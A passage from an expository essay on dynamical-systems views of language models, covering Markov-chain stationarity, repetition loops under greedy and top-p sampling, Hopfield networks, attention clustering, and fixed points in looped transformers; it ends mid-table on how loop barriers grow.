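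In practice, software stores intermediate results in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, proves that this cache is also an exact state. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a new token doesn't change the results for earlier ones, and the cache and the new token together give the same logits as a computation from scratch.

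The two descriptions can stop being equivalent once the window is full. If the software deletes the oldest token, the cached results for the remaining tokens still contain information from it, because the model computed them while that token was visible. Recomputing from the shortened text removes that information. Two programs that both "keep the last 1,024 tokens" can therefore produce different probabilities for the next token, and in the program that reuses cached results, the state includes more than the visible window.

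### Generation as a Markov chain

The simplest case to analyse is a program that recomputes everything from a window of at most K tokens and deletes the oldest token whenever a new one would not fit. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V + V² + … + Vᴷ possible contexts, a finite number. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that such a program, treated as a Markov chain over these contexts, has exactly one stationary distribution, a set of probabilities over contexts that the update rule leaves unchanged, and that it approaches this distribution from every prompt.

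The proof assumes a positive temperature and a sampler that can draw any token in the vocabulary. Contexts shorter than K occur at most once in a run, because the text grows until the window is full. From then on, the chain can move from any full window to any other in exactly K steps, by writing the second window's tokens one after another, which pushes out the first window's tokens. Such a path may be extremely improbable, but its probability is not zero. So no set of full windows can trap the chain unless it contains all of them.

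Under these assumptions, a language model has no separate attractors, and its contexts do not divide into basins. A loop, a favourite topic or a persona can be metastable at most.

A model with two tokens and a window of three shows what this means. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny network on a sequence of zeros and ones in which each digit depends on whether the sum of the previous three is even or odd. Let the next digit be 0 after an even sum and 1 after an odd one. A model that always follows this rule moves through the eight full windows in four separate cycles:

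- 000 leads to itself.
- 111 leads to itself.
- 010 and 101 alternate.
- 001, 011, 110 and 100 follow one another and then repeat.

With greedy decoding, each cycle is an attractor. Now suppose the model samples, and the correct digit's logit is always 2 higher than the other's. The model writes a wrong digit with probability 1/(1 + exp(2/T)), and in this example every wrong digit moves it into a different cycle. The mean residence time in a cycle is 3.7 steps at T = 2, 8.4 steps at T = 1 and about 22,000 steps at T = 0.2. The stationary distribution gives every window a probability of one eighth at all three temperatures, so we can't tell from it whether a run changes cycle every few steps or stays in one for thousands.

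Zekri and colleagues' trained network showed a similar dependence on temperature. It reached its stationary distribution in about 30 steps at T = 2 and about 300 at T = 1, but had not reached it after a million steps at T = 0.2.

The numbers are much larger for a real model. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible full windows. A computer that had written a billion tokens per second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10²⁷ tokens.

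Zekri and colleagues also give a bound on how fast the chain forgets its prompt. After n steps, the probability of any context differs from its long-run share by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ε is the smallest probability of moving from one full window to another in K steps, and the brackets mean rounding down. But the probabilities of moving from one window to all the Vᴷ windows add up to 1, so ε cannot exceed 1/Vᴷ. For GPT-2 the bound therefore stays close to 1, and so excludes nothing, until the text is more than 10⁴⁸¹⁶ tokens long. To illustrate the bound for real models, Zekri and colleagues set ε to one in a million. With GPT-2's vocabulary, ε is already below one in a billion for a window of two tokens.

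Convergence can be fast even when the bound is useless. If a model gave every token the same probability, its window would be completely random after 1,024 tokens, so the chain would reach its stationary distribution exactly, although ε would still be about 10⁻⁴⁸¹⁴. The theorem establishes that a single long-run distribution exists. Finding out how long a model keeps up a particular behaviour requires measurement or a different proof.

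Such a proof exists for masked language models, which fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana and Wolf, 2026) studies a chain that repeatedly hides a token and draws a replacement, so the text keeps its length n. If tokens influence each other weakly enough (a high-temperature condition), the chain approaches its long-run distribution in about n log n steps. At low temperature, the chain takes exponentially long to leave some regions of similar meaning, which is metastability in the strict sense, provided the model favours certain tokens by a sufficient margin everywhere. Both results concern a model that revises a text in place, not one that writes from left to right.

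### Greedy decoding, truncated sampling and the end of a text

Each assumption in the Markov chain argument fails in some common setting. Greedy decoding allows only one next token, so with a fixed window the text must end in a cycle. Pakniyat proves this from the fact that the number of contexts is finite, so some context must recur, and greedy decoding then continues it the same way as before. These cycles are real attractors, and a prompt belongs to the basin of the cycle in which its text ends. The proof requires a fixed rule for breaking ties. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that greedy decoding is deterministic only if the weights, the prompt, the decoding settings and the numerical environment all stay the same.

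The loops in greedy decoding often repeat after a few words. Pakniyat goes too far in calling them a direct consequence of this theorem, because the theorem allows a cycle to be as long as the number of contexts. If each context had a fixed next token chosen at random, a text would typically run for something like 10²⁴⁰⁷ tokens before it repeated, by the arithmetic of the birthday paradox. The finite window cannot explain why real loops are so short, so the explanation has to come from the probabilities that the model has learned.

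The window explains why a loop can be exactly periodic. Nardo (2023), in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, considers a window filled with 2,048 zeros. If the model adds another zero and the program deletes the first, the new context is identical to the old one. The model cannot respond to the total number of zeros, because its input is the same after 5,000 zeros as after 3,000. A text that repeats "the dog and" cycles through three different windows. Nardo calls such sets of windows absorbing if the model is unlikely to leave them. In the standard definition, leaving an absorbing class is impossible, so both examples are only metastable if the model samples from the whole vocabulary at a positive temperature.

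Repetition loops can become absorbing if the sampler discards unlikely tokens. A common method called top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9. If the token that continues a loop has a probability of 0.93, only that token is kept, so the model is certain to write it. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, call such a position locked. They prove that with a threshold above one half, top-p locks a position exactly when the continuing token's probability reaches the threshold, and that sampling from the full vocabulary never locks a position.

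When the loop fills a fixed window, the same few contexts repeat. If all their positions are locked, the chain can never leave, and the loop is a true attractor. If several loops are locked, each has its own stationary distribution, so the uniqueness that Zekri and colleagues proved is lost. Pakniyat's theorem that at least one stationary distribution exists still holds, because it requires only a finite number of contexts. The same loop in the same model can therefore be an attractor or a metastable state, depending on one sampler setting.

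The remaining exception is the end of the text. Most models can write a special token that marks the end, and the program then stops. The chain can represent this with a "finished" state that it can enter but not leave. If the finished state can be reached from every context, a finite chain reaches it with probability one. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) applies this standard result to language models with finitely many states. Under these conditions, the single stationary distribution puts all its weight on the finished state. Strictly speaking, the only attractor is then a text that has ended, and any theme or loop before it is metastable. The quasi-stationary distribution describes such themes and loops better because it covers only the runs that have not yet finished.

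Truncated sampling can interfere with this ending too. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) constructs a model that finishes every text with probability one when it samples from the full vocabulary, but can run forever under a decoder that discards unlikely tokens. If the end token is never likely enough for the decoder to keep, the model can never write it.

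### Contexts that keep growing

No tokens need to be deleted until the window is full, so the context only grows. Each state is one token longer than the last, so the process never returns to an earlier state. As Farid notes, a claim about a loop in a growing context therefore refers only to the recent tokens. The model can also respond to the number of repetitions, which it could not do when the window was full of zeros.

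This opens up a possibility that the finite chain excludes. Suppose a loop has repeated n times, and the probability of leaving it during the next repetition is 1/(n + 1)². The probability of never leaving is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2.

Half of all runs stay in the loop forever, even though an exit is possible during every repetition. If the probability of leaving is 1/(n + 1) instead, the corresponding product is zero and every run eventually leaves, although the mean residence time is infinite. Chen and Wang state that, in general, when sampling from the full vocabulary, a run has a positive chance of never leaving if and only if the exit probabilities of all future repetitions add up to a finite number.

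The semiotic physics post originally claimed that the probability of any particular continuation falls to zero as the continuation gets longer. Commenters pointed out that a product of infinitely many numbers below 1 can still be positive, so the revised version requires token probabilities to stay below a fixed limit less than 1. A model with a finite context window that samples from the full vocabulary always meets this requirement. For a model with unlimited context, the requirement is an assumption, and it fails if repetition pushes token probabilities ever closer to 1.

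When the context reaches its maximum length, the program has to stop, delete old text or replace it with a summary, and each choice gives a different long-run system. Only measurement can show whether the probability of leaving a loop falls as the loop repeats, and by how much.

### Users and tools

So far, the next state has depended only on the present state and the sampler's random draws. A user's message is an additional input from outside the system, which makes the system externally driven. If u is the message, the update rule for a reply is s → F(s, u), and predicting where repeated steps lead requires knowing what the user will write.

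Tools sometimes have the same effect. Pakniyat describes a model with tools as a system that switches between two modes. When the model writes a tool call, generation pauses, an outside program runs, and its output is added to the context before the model continues. If the tool is a calculator, the context determines the output, so the calculator becomes part of the update rule. A tool that edits files adds those files to the state. The output of a web search depends on what other people publish, so the search drives the system from outside.

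One way to recover an ordinary dynamical system is to include the source of the messages. If a second model or a fixed script replaces the user, the pair forms a closed system with its own update rule, and it may have attractors. Those attractors belong to the pair, so where two copies of a model end up when they talk to each other doesn't establish where one of them would end up with a person who changes the subject.

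Mathematicians also define attractors for driven systems. In a simple example, each step halves the state x and adds an input u, so x → x/2 + u. With a constant input of 1, the state settles at 2. If the inputs alternate between 1 and −1, it ends up alternating between 2/3 and −2/3. With irregular inputs it never settles, but if two copies start 8 units apart and receive the same inputs, they are less than a hundredth of a unit apart after ten steps.

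To define the attractor at a given moment, we start the system earlier and earlier, using the inputs that actually occurred, and see where it is at that moment. In the example, all starting points lead to the same value, which is the latest input, plus half the one before, plus a quarter of the one before that, and so on. This value is the pullback attractor. At each step, the update rule combines it with the new input to give the attractor at the next step.

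A pullback attractor gives an exact meaning to the claim that the opening of a conversation no longer matters. One could test the claim by sending the same scripted messages to conversations with different openings and checking whether the replies become alike. The messages would have to be scripted because real users react to the replies, so different replies would soon lead to different messages. The test would only be approximate, because the definition requires an unlimited past and a conversation has a first message. If the context window is short, the openings may stop mattering only because the program has deleted them.

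Under the pullback definition, the destination depends on the inputs as well as the model. In the halving example, anyone who chooses the inputs can steer the state to any value.

Treating the random draws as inputs, and giving two copies of the system the same draws, does not turn metastable states back into attractors. In the noisy double well with very small time steps, two balls that start in different valleys and receive identical kicks eventually land in the same valley and then draw together. The pullback attractor is a single point that moves between the valleys over time, so the two valleys are no longer separate attractors.

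### Does the complexity lie in the rule or in its repetition?

In the discussion of semiotic physics, one commenter doubted that the approach would lead to deep insights. Physicists often begin with a simple rule and ask how repeating it produces complex patterns. In the commenter's view, a language model's rule is already extremely complicated and repeating it may not add much, so it would be better to study the network itself than to treat it as a black box and observe its trajectories. The commenter allowed that some of the mathematical tools might still be useful, and that studying trajectories could become more worthwhile if models came to do more of their work through written reasoning or in large groups.

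One reply, from Nardo's post, is to separate the network, which turns a context into probabilities, from the process that arises when a program keeps sampling tokens and deleting old ones. People interact with the process. Nardo compares this to a chess program. Its moves depend entirely on the computer's processor, but studying the processor isn't necessarily the best way to understand how the program plays. The analogy is fair, but it shows only that some higher-level description can be useful, not that attractors and basins are the right one.

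Some questions are about what happens over many steps. For example, a single step gives almost no evidence about whether a behaviour ever ends. The weights alone don't determine the answer, because changing the sampler can turn a metastable loop into an absorbing one.

The objection still holds for the question of why the network assigns those probabilities, which a measured residence time does not explain. But the change that the commenter thought possible has largely happened. Reasoning models write long stretches of working before they answer, and agents alternate between writing and calling tools, so more of the work now happens across many steps than when the objection was made.

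## Layers as time: from networks built with attractors to transformers

The layers of an ordinary transformer cannot have attractors in the strict sense, because each layer applies a different rule and the computation stops after the last one. Some other neural networks apply the same rule repeatedly, so they can settle into true fixed points. They also illustrate the evidence needed to establish that a network has a fixed point.

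### Hopfield networks

John Hopfield described the best-known example in 1982 as a model of memory. A Hopfield network has N units, each with the value +1 or −1, and its state is the list of all N values. Every pair of units i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ, which is the same in both directions. At each step the network picks one unit and adds up the values of the others, multiplied by the weights:

hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼsⱼ.

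The unit becomes +1 if this sum is positive, becomes −1 if it is negative, and keeps its value if the sum is zero.

Setting each weight to wᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ stores a pattern p. If the pattern is (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1) and the network starts at (−1, +1, −1, +1, +1), the first and last units are wrong. The sum for the first unit is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so it flips to +1. The sum for the last unit is now −4, so it flips to −1. The network has recovered the pattern, and no further update changes it.

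Hopfield's energy function explains why this works:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over all i and j that differ. Unit i contributes −sᵢhᵢ to the energy. If an update flips the unit, its new value has the same sign as hᵢ, so its contribution changes from |hᵢ| to −|hᵢ| and the energy falls by 2|hᵢ|. In the example, the energy falls from 2 to −2 and then to −10. It can never rise, and the network has only finitely many states, so every run ends at a fixed point.

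Of the 32 possible states, the 16 with at most two wrong units are in the pattern's basin. The other 16 lead to the pattern with every sign reversed, which has the same energy, so the network has stored that one too. Storing several patterns means adding up their weights, which also creates unintended fixed points, such as a unit-by-unit majority vote of three patterns.

The argument holds only if the weights are symmetric and the units update one at a time. If two units with values +1 and −1 and a weight of 1 between them updated simultaneously, they would swap values forever.

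### Fixed points in trained recurrent networks

A recurrent network that has learned its weights from examples usually has asymmetric weights and no known energy function. David Sussillo and Omri Barak showed in *Opening the Black Box* (2013) how to find its fixed points anyway. If f(x) is the velocity of the network at state x, then ½|f(x)|² is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. They minimised this quantity numerically, starting from many states the network visited while performing its task. Minima where it is small but positive lie in slow regions, such as ghosts. The Jacobian at each minimum then shows which directions attract and which repel.

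One of their networks received occasional positive or negative pulses on three channels and had to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each. The trained network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of signs, with saddles between them. A pulse that changed a sign pushed the state past a saddle into the next basin.

In both kinds of network, the evidence for calling a state an "attractor" is the same. The rule is the same at every step, the researchers know the full state, and they can identify a state that the rule leaves unchanged and check that nearby states return to it.

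### Attention as one step of a Hopfield network

In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues connected these networks to transformers. Their "modern" Hopfield network stores patterns x₁, x₂ and so on, which are lists of ordinary numbers. Its state ξ is another such list, and the update replaces it with a weighted average of the patterns:

ξ → Σ pⱼxⱼ, with pⱼ proportional to exp(β xⱼ·ξ).

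The dot product xⱼ·ξ is large if pattern j resembles the state, so similar patterns get more weight. A larger β concentrates the weight on the best match. Attention uses the same formula. It compares one token's vector with those of the other tokens, converts the comparisons to weights with a softmax, and takes a weighted average.

This network also has an energy function, ½|ξ|² − (1/β) log Σ exp(β xⱼ·ξ), and each update lowers it by at least half the squared length of the step. In the simplest case, the patterns are the numbers 1 and −1, and the update becomes ξ → tanh(βξ). For β up to 1, every starting state converges to 0, the average of the two patterns. For β = 2, the update has stable fixed points near 0.96 and −0.96. A state that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.54, 0.79 and 0.92 as it approaches the positive fixed point.

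A transformer layer takes only the first of these steps. The next layer has different weights and different "stored patterns", because those patterns are the other tokens' lists, which every layer rewrites. Attention also averages a transformed version of the lists it compares, and the layer adds the result to the old list instead of replacing it. So the modern Hopfield reading shows that the attention formula is one step of a process with real fixed points, but not that a transformer carries out that process or gets close to its fixed points.

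Ramsauer and colleagues call a fixed point near the average of several similar patterns a "metastable state". If a metastable state is one that the network leaves after a long stay, that name is wrong, because repeated updates would never move the network away from a fixed point.

### Tokens that pull on each other

To study many layers at once, mathematicians have simplified the transformer until every layer follows the same rule. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, treat each token as a point on a sphere and depth as continuous time. Token i moves according to

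dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ, with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ).

The weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each token, and Pᵢ removes the part of the motion that would take the token off the sphere. Each token therefore moves towards a weighted average of all tokens, with nearby tokens weighted more than distant ones. The parameter β is the inverse temperature of the attention softmax. It is unrelated to the sampling temperature, and the motion is deterministic.

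Earlier proofs, which Geshkovski and colleagues review, show that with three or more dimensions almost every starting arrangement eventually collapses to a single point. How long this takes depends on β. For two tokens at an angle φ, each moves towards the other at the speed

sin φ / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos φ))).

If the tokens are a tenth of a radian apart, the gap halves in about 0.7 time units, whether β is 4 or 8. If they are at right angles, their speed is 0.018 for β = 4 and 0.0003 for β = 8. Tokens that start close together merge quickly, and the resulting clusters then hardly move.

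The theorem of Geshkovski and colleagues makes this precise for n tokens. Suppose that they start in several small caps on the sphere, where a cap contains all points x with x·w ≥ 1 − ε for some centre w. Let α be the largest dot product between points in different caps after each cap has doubled its ε. If the caps are far enough apart for the given β, the tokens within each cap come exponentially close to each other, and no token leaves its doubled cap before the time

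(ε/n) exp((1 − α)β).

For five tokens in two caps at right angles with ε = 0.01, the theorem applies once β exceeds about 16. It guarantees that the clusters stay apart until about time 400 for β = 20 and about time 78 million for β = 40. Its bound on the time the clusters take to form is below 500 in both cases.

The formula looks like Kramers' formula, but the mechanism is different. The energy function rises steadily as the tokens move, and the separate clusters sit on an almost flat slope instead of in a well. The clusters last because tokens in one give exponentially little weight to tokens in the other. Like the slow passages that Hancock and colleagues call metastable, the merging requires no noise.

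Geshkovski and colleagues also simulated five tokens on a circle with β = 4. Two clusters had formed by about time 9 and stayed in place until about time 356. No arrangement of five tokens meets the theorem's condition at such a small β, so long-lived clusters probably occur in more cases than the proof covers.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Every token attends to every other token, not just to earlier ones as in a model that writes text.
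- All layers use the same attention rule, without the matrices that real models learn for comparing and averaging tokens.
- Attention is the only operation. Real layers also process each token separately.
- Depth is continuous and unlimited, and the sphere stands in for the normalisation steps of a real model.
- The tokens start in well-separated caps, and β is large enough for the number of tokens.

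### Do trained transformers behave this way?

Farid tested the clustering picture on GPT-2. He scaled every token's list to length one, averaged the lists and measured the length of the average. This order parameter is 1 if all tokens point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are spread evenly. In a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, it rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, as the idealised model predicts. In the trained model it was already 0.81 at the start and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

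Training thus removed the steady synchronisation across layers. Farid suggests that the learned parts of the model might oppose it, much as oscillators with different natural frequencies are harder to synchronise, but he has not tested this. GPT-2 may not be typical, since Geshkovski and colleagues cite several studies that observed tokens becoming too uniform in trained transformers.

The measurement can't confirm or refute the metastability theorem, because a single number does not show how many clusters there are. One loose cloud of tokens and two tight clusters of equal size 74 degrees apart can both give an order parameter of 0.8. Testing the theorem on a trained model would require counting the clusters at each layer and measuring how far apart they are.

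Disturbing the state tests attraction more directly. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the last token's list at 64 points along the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The lists for 1,000 text samples followed similar curved paths when projected onto a few main directions of variation. The researchers then moved the state to other places in this projection and followed it through the next twelve half-layers. After a disturbance at layer 0 or layer 7, the state tended to move back. After disturbances at later layers, it also moved systematically, but not towards its original position.

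Fernando and Guitchounts call the result preliminary and the dynamics "attractor-like". They found a pull in the early layers towards a moving path, not towards a state that the layers leave unchanged. A low-dimensional projection can also be misleading, and the last token's list is only part of the state. If Fernando and Guitchounts left the other tokens undisturbed, attention could have restored the lost information from them. The early layers would then correct errors without the whole state tending to return to the path.

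### Sensitivity over a few dozen layers

The standard measure of whether nearby states separate or draw together is the Lyapunov exponent. Over K steps, it is

Λ = (1/K) log σ,

where σ is the largest factor by which the K steps together stretch any small displacement. A positive value means that some displacement grows, and a negative value means that all of them shrink. In most systems the exponent of interest is the limit as K goes to infinity. The layers of a transformer run out long before that, so only finite-time exponents make sense.

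A finite-time exponent can even have the opposite sign from the long-run exponent. A ball that starts just beside the hilltop in the double well has an exponent of about 0.1 over its first few steps, because small displacements there grow by a tenth per step. The ball eventually settles in a valley, where small displacements shrink by a fifth per step, and the exponent approaches −0.22. A finite-time exponent describes only one stretch of one path, so we can't tell from it whether the path ends at an attractor.

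Farid measured these exponents on eight 16-token prompts in Pythia, a family of open models with published copies from different stages of training. In the fully trained 6-layer and 12-layer models, the exponents correspond to a roughly thousandfold magnification of the most sensitive displacement across the whole stack, compared with about two hundredfold before training. Part of this magnification comes from the growth of the lists themselves. Still, these models do not pull all nearby states together between the first layer and the last.

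Training increased the sensitivity of individual layers much more than that of the whole stack. Even after correcting for the growth of the lists, the average exponent of a single layer rose from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model. The stack's exponent per layer rose only from 0.87 to a little over 1.1, because successive layers stretch different directions. If one layer stretches displacements tenfold in one direction and shrinks them tenfold in another, and the next layer does the opposite, the two together leave displacements unchanged. Judging a forward pass by its most sensitive layers would therefore greatly overestimate how fast errors grow.

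These results are compatible with those of Fernando and Guitchounts. Farid used a different model and measured only the most sensitive direction, and a system can magnify one direction while shrinking many others.

### Transformers that repeat a block

Looped or recurrent-depth transformers run the same block of layers many times before producing each token. Many of them supply the original input again on every pass (input injection). If e is the input and x the internal state, the update rule is x → R(x, e). Because the rule and the input stay the same and the passes can continue indefinitely, the strict definitions apply again, but only to the computation of a single token and not to the text as a whole.

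*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) introduced Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. When the model ran its looped block 128 times, the states of many tokens settled at a fixed point, some orbited, and a few, which the paper calls "sliders", kept drifting in one direction. The same patterns appeared from several random starting states, which suggests wide basins of attraction. The paper speculates that the orbits might help with arithmetic and that the sliders might count the passes.

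Orbits and sliders were rare when Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, classified every token in a test set of school mathematics problems. In Huginn, about 0.02 percent of tokens did something other than settle at a fixed point. The share rose to 0.14 percent with the long persona instructions that the original study used for its pictures of orbits. The researchers chose the classifier's thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages depend on them, but orbits and sliders were rare at every setting they tried.

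They also compared four looped models over 128 passes. Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama quickly approached fixed points, while Ouro, which receives its input only once, kept drifting. Ouro's steps shrank, but shrinking steps do not guarantee convergence. For example, steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in the same direction cover an unlimited distance.

In the three models that settle, each layer of the block has its own fixed point, so the state goes through the same series of positions on every pass. This is a repeating sequence if time is counted in layers, and a fixed point if it is counted in passes through the block. Both descriptions are valid, so anyone reporting "cycles" in a looped model has to specify the unit of time.

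Why do some designs settle and others drift? One explanation splits the rule into a part that carries the old state forward, a part that adds the input, and everything else:

x → Ax + Be + (the rest).

If A were 0.5 and the rest of the update were zero, the state would settle at 2Be. If A were 1, the state would keep growing by Be on every pass. *Parcae* (2026) shows that a common earlier design that simply adds the input to the state has A equal to the identity, which puts it exactly on the border of stability. In trained models that combine state and input through a learned matrix, Blayney and colleagues found that the largest absolute eigenvalue of A was between 0.24 and 0.52.

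This analysis leaves out the rest of the rule, which can matter more than A. The rule for the ball in the double well also carries the old position forward unchanged and adds a correction, so this analysis would put the ball on the border too, yet it settles. Whether a fixed point is stable depends on the Jacobian of the whole rule.

An experiment provides better evidence. Blayney and colleagues trained versions of a small Parcae model in which A was a single number they set themselves. They used at most 16 passes in training, then ran the models for up to 128. Beyond 16 passes, the predictions stayed about as good with A at 0.25, but got worse with A at 1, where the state kept growing.

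### Settling on a wrong answer

In smaller looped models that solve puzzles, researchers can compare where the state goes with whether the answer is right. Some of these models rely on convergence by design, such as those in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026), which stop computing when the state converges. But convergence doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, a small looped network, reliably settles when run on a set of abstract grid puzzles but gets only 1.3 percent of them exactly right.

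Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, also found the opposite problem, correct answers that do not last. They studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, another looped network, trained on very hard Sudokus. On puzzles missing only a row or a single cell, it often found the solution and then made it wrong on later passes. It kept its answer stable only about 75 percent of the time. Adding easier puzzles to the training data fixed this, so this model had to learn to keep a correct answer stable.

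On hard Sudokus, the state sometimes stayed near a wrong answer for many passes and then suddenly jumped to the right one. Ren and Liu describe this as competition between a true and a false attractor. But the model's rule has no randomness, so if the state eventually leaves the wrong answer, that answer cannot be an attractor. A saddle or a ghost would fit those cases better. Only the runs where the state never leaves could involve an actual attractor at a wrong answer, similar to the unintended fixed points of a Hopfield network.

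A looped model can fail without getting stuck at a fixed point. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, examined 4,320 Sudokus that one copy of the Tiny Recursive Model had failed to solve even with many extra passes. The state was almost at rest in only 239 cases and kept moving irregularly in 4,073. The idea that failed runs are stuck at a wrong fixed point would therefore describe about one failure in eighteen, and a model that stops only once its state converges might never stop in most of the others.

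Shi and colleagues then added random perturbations to the 239 resting states, some as large as the state itself, and continued for 64 more passes. The wrong answer returned every time, but the internal state returned to its old neighbourhood after only 75 percent of the smallest perturbations and 6.8 percent of the largest. The answer is an observable that many different internal states produce, so it can return when the state does not. Some of the states may also have been returning slowly. The median estimate for the largest eigenvalue was 0.919 in absolute value. At that value, about half a percent of a displacement along the slowest direction remains after 64 passes, which is far more than the test allowed.

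After a kick, nearly all of the moving runs also returned to the region where they had been wandering, and even the largest kicks led to a correct answer in only 0.13 percent of trials. A chaotic attractor would behave this way, but Shi and colleagues do not claim to have found one, since 64 passes cannot show that the state stays in the region forever.

Changing the input worked much better than disturbing the state. Shi and colleagues filled in a tentative digit, which changes the update rule because the model receives the puzzle again on every pass. In one example, the state had been changing by less than a millionth of its size per pass. With the extra digit, it changed by more than a fifth on the next pass and later reached the correct solution.

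For small networks that solve 4×4 Sudokus, they proved with computer assistance how this can happen. As the input changes continuously, the wrong stable fixed point meets an unstable one and both vanish. This is the standard way to create a ghost, so when the input is just past the point of collision, the state could still spend many passes near the wrong answer. That may be one reason why, with the same changed input, the model solved some puzzles when restarted from the initial state but not when it continued from the failed state.

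## Repetition loops as wells that deepen

A language model that keeps repeating a sentence resembles the noisy ball in a valley more closely than any other case that people call an attractor. While the loop lasts, each future context is the current one plus more repetitions of that sentence, so the model's logits for those contexts give the exact probability of leaving the loop at each step, at any temperature.

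Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) give a typical example in *Learning to Break the Loop*. Using greedy decoding, a model about the size of the larger versions of GPT-2 continued an article about a lunar crater. After one sentence about the crater's age, it wrote that the South Crater lies on the southern edge of the northern highlands, then repeated that sentence over and over. People almost never write like this. In the Wikipedia articles used to train the model, only about 0.02 percent of sentences repeat the one before.

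### How a loop starts and strengthens itself

Xu and colleagues pasted up to 100 copies of a sentence into the context and recorded the probability of every token in the next copy. After a single copy, more than 90 percent of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that repeating "Answer is A" raises the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

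Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a shortcut, which is to predict whichever token followed the same words earlier in the text. This works well for names and set phrases, but every copy of a sentence adds another match. The probability of repetition rises fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with, and greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences.

The shortcut explains why a loop continues better than why it starts. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trace the start of many loops to errors in learning. One of their models, the student OpenThinker3-1.5B, learned from reasoning written by a larger teacher model, QwQ-32B. With greedy decoding on competition mathematics, the student looped in 30 percent of its answers and the teacher in 4 percent. If the student had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly,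 it could not have looped so much more often.

They reproduced the problem in a small transformer trained on walks through a maze-like graph. At a junction with five branches, the training walks took the correct branch with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. If the network cannot tell which branch is correct, its best guess is to give each one a probability of 0.14. Going back is then the most probable single step, so greedy decoding goes back and forth between the start and the junction. The trained network looped in this way. When one training walk in a thousand was an endless loop, the early steps hardly changed, but after a few rounds the probability of going back rose towards 1. A little repetition in the training data may therefore be enough to make loops self-reinforcing, although nobody has established that this is the cause in large models.

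### The probability of leaving

Consider one step of a loop. Let a be the token that continues it, and let Δ(y) = z(a) − z(y) be the logit gap between a and a competing token y. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z(a)/T) gives

p(stay) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−Δ(y)/T)),

where the sum runs over all tokens except a. Suppose there are three competitors, with gaps of 2, 3 and 3. The model leaves the loop at this step with a probability of 19 percent at T = 1, 2.3 percent at T = 0.5 and 0.035 percent at T = 0.25. The nearest competitor accounts for 58 percent of the sum at the highest of these temperatures and 96 percent at the lowest. At low temperature, the chance of leaving is therefore close to exp(−Δ/T), where Δ is the smallest gap.

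The probability of completing a whole cycle is the product of these probabilities over all the tokens in the loop. Farid proves that as T approaches zero, the probability r of leaving during a cycle approaches

r ≈ m · exp(−Δ/T),

where Δ is now the smallest gap anywhere in the cycle and m is the number of exits that have this gap. This is the exponential factor of Kramers' formula, with the smallest logit gap as the barrier and the sampling temperature as the noise.

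Unlike a ball in a valley, which needs many small kicks to climb the hill, a text can leave a loop with a single sampled token, so the number of exits m replaces the curvatures in Kramers' formula. The loop also changes over time, because each completed cycle adds another copy of the repeated text to the context and changes the gaps, whereas the ball's landscape stays the same however long it stays there.

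The definition of leaving matters here too. This calculation counts the first token that differs from the loop as an exit, but a text that changes one word may return to the loop soon after. This differs from the case of a ball that reaches the other valley, because the ball is then in a different basin.

The formula follows from the softmax and would hold for a model with random weights. But we have to measure how large the gaps are and how they change as the loop repeats.

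### Three ways for the barrier to grow

Let Δ₁ be the barrier in the first cycle. A run can stay in the loop forever if the exit probabilities of all future cycles have a finite sum. Whether they do depends on how fast the barrier grows, and Farid works out three cases.

| Barrier in cycle c | Chance of leaving in cycle c | Outcome without a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: Δ₁ + b(c − 1) | Falls by a constant factor each cycle | At every temperature, a run has a positive chance of never leaving |
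| Logarithmic: Δ₁ + γ ln c | Falls like 1/c^(γ/T) | Below T = γ, a run has a positive chance of never leaving; at or above it, every run leaves |
| Saturating at Δ∞ | Levels off above zero | Every run leaves, but the mean wait grows like exp(Δ∞/T) as T falls |

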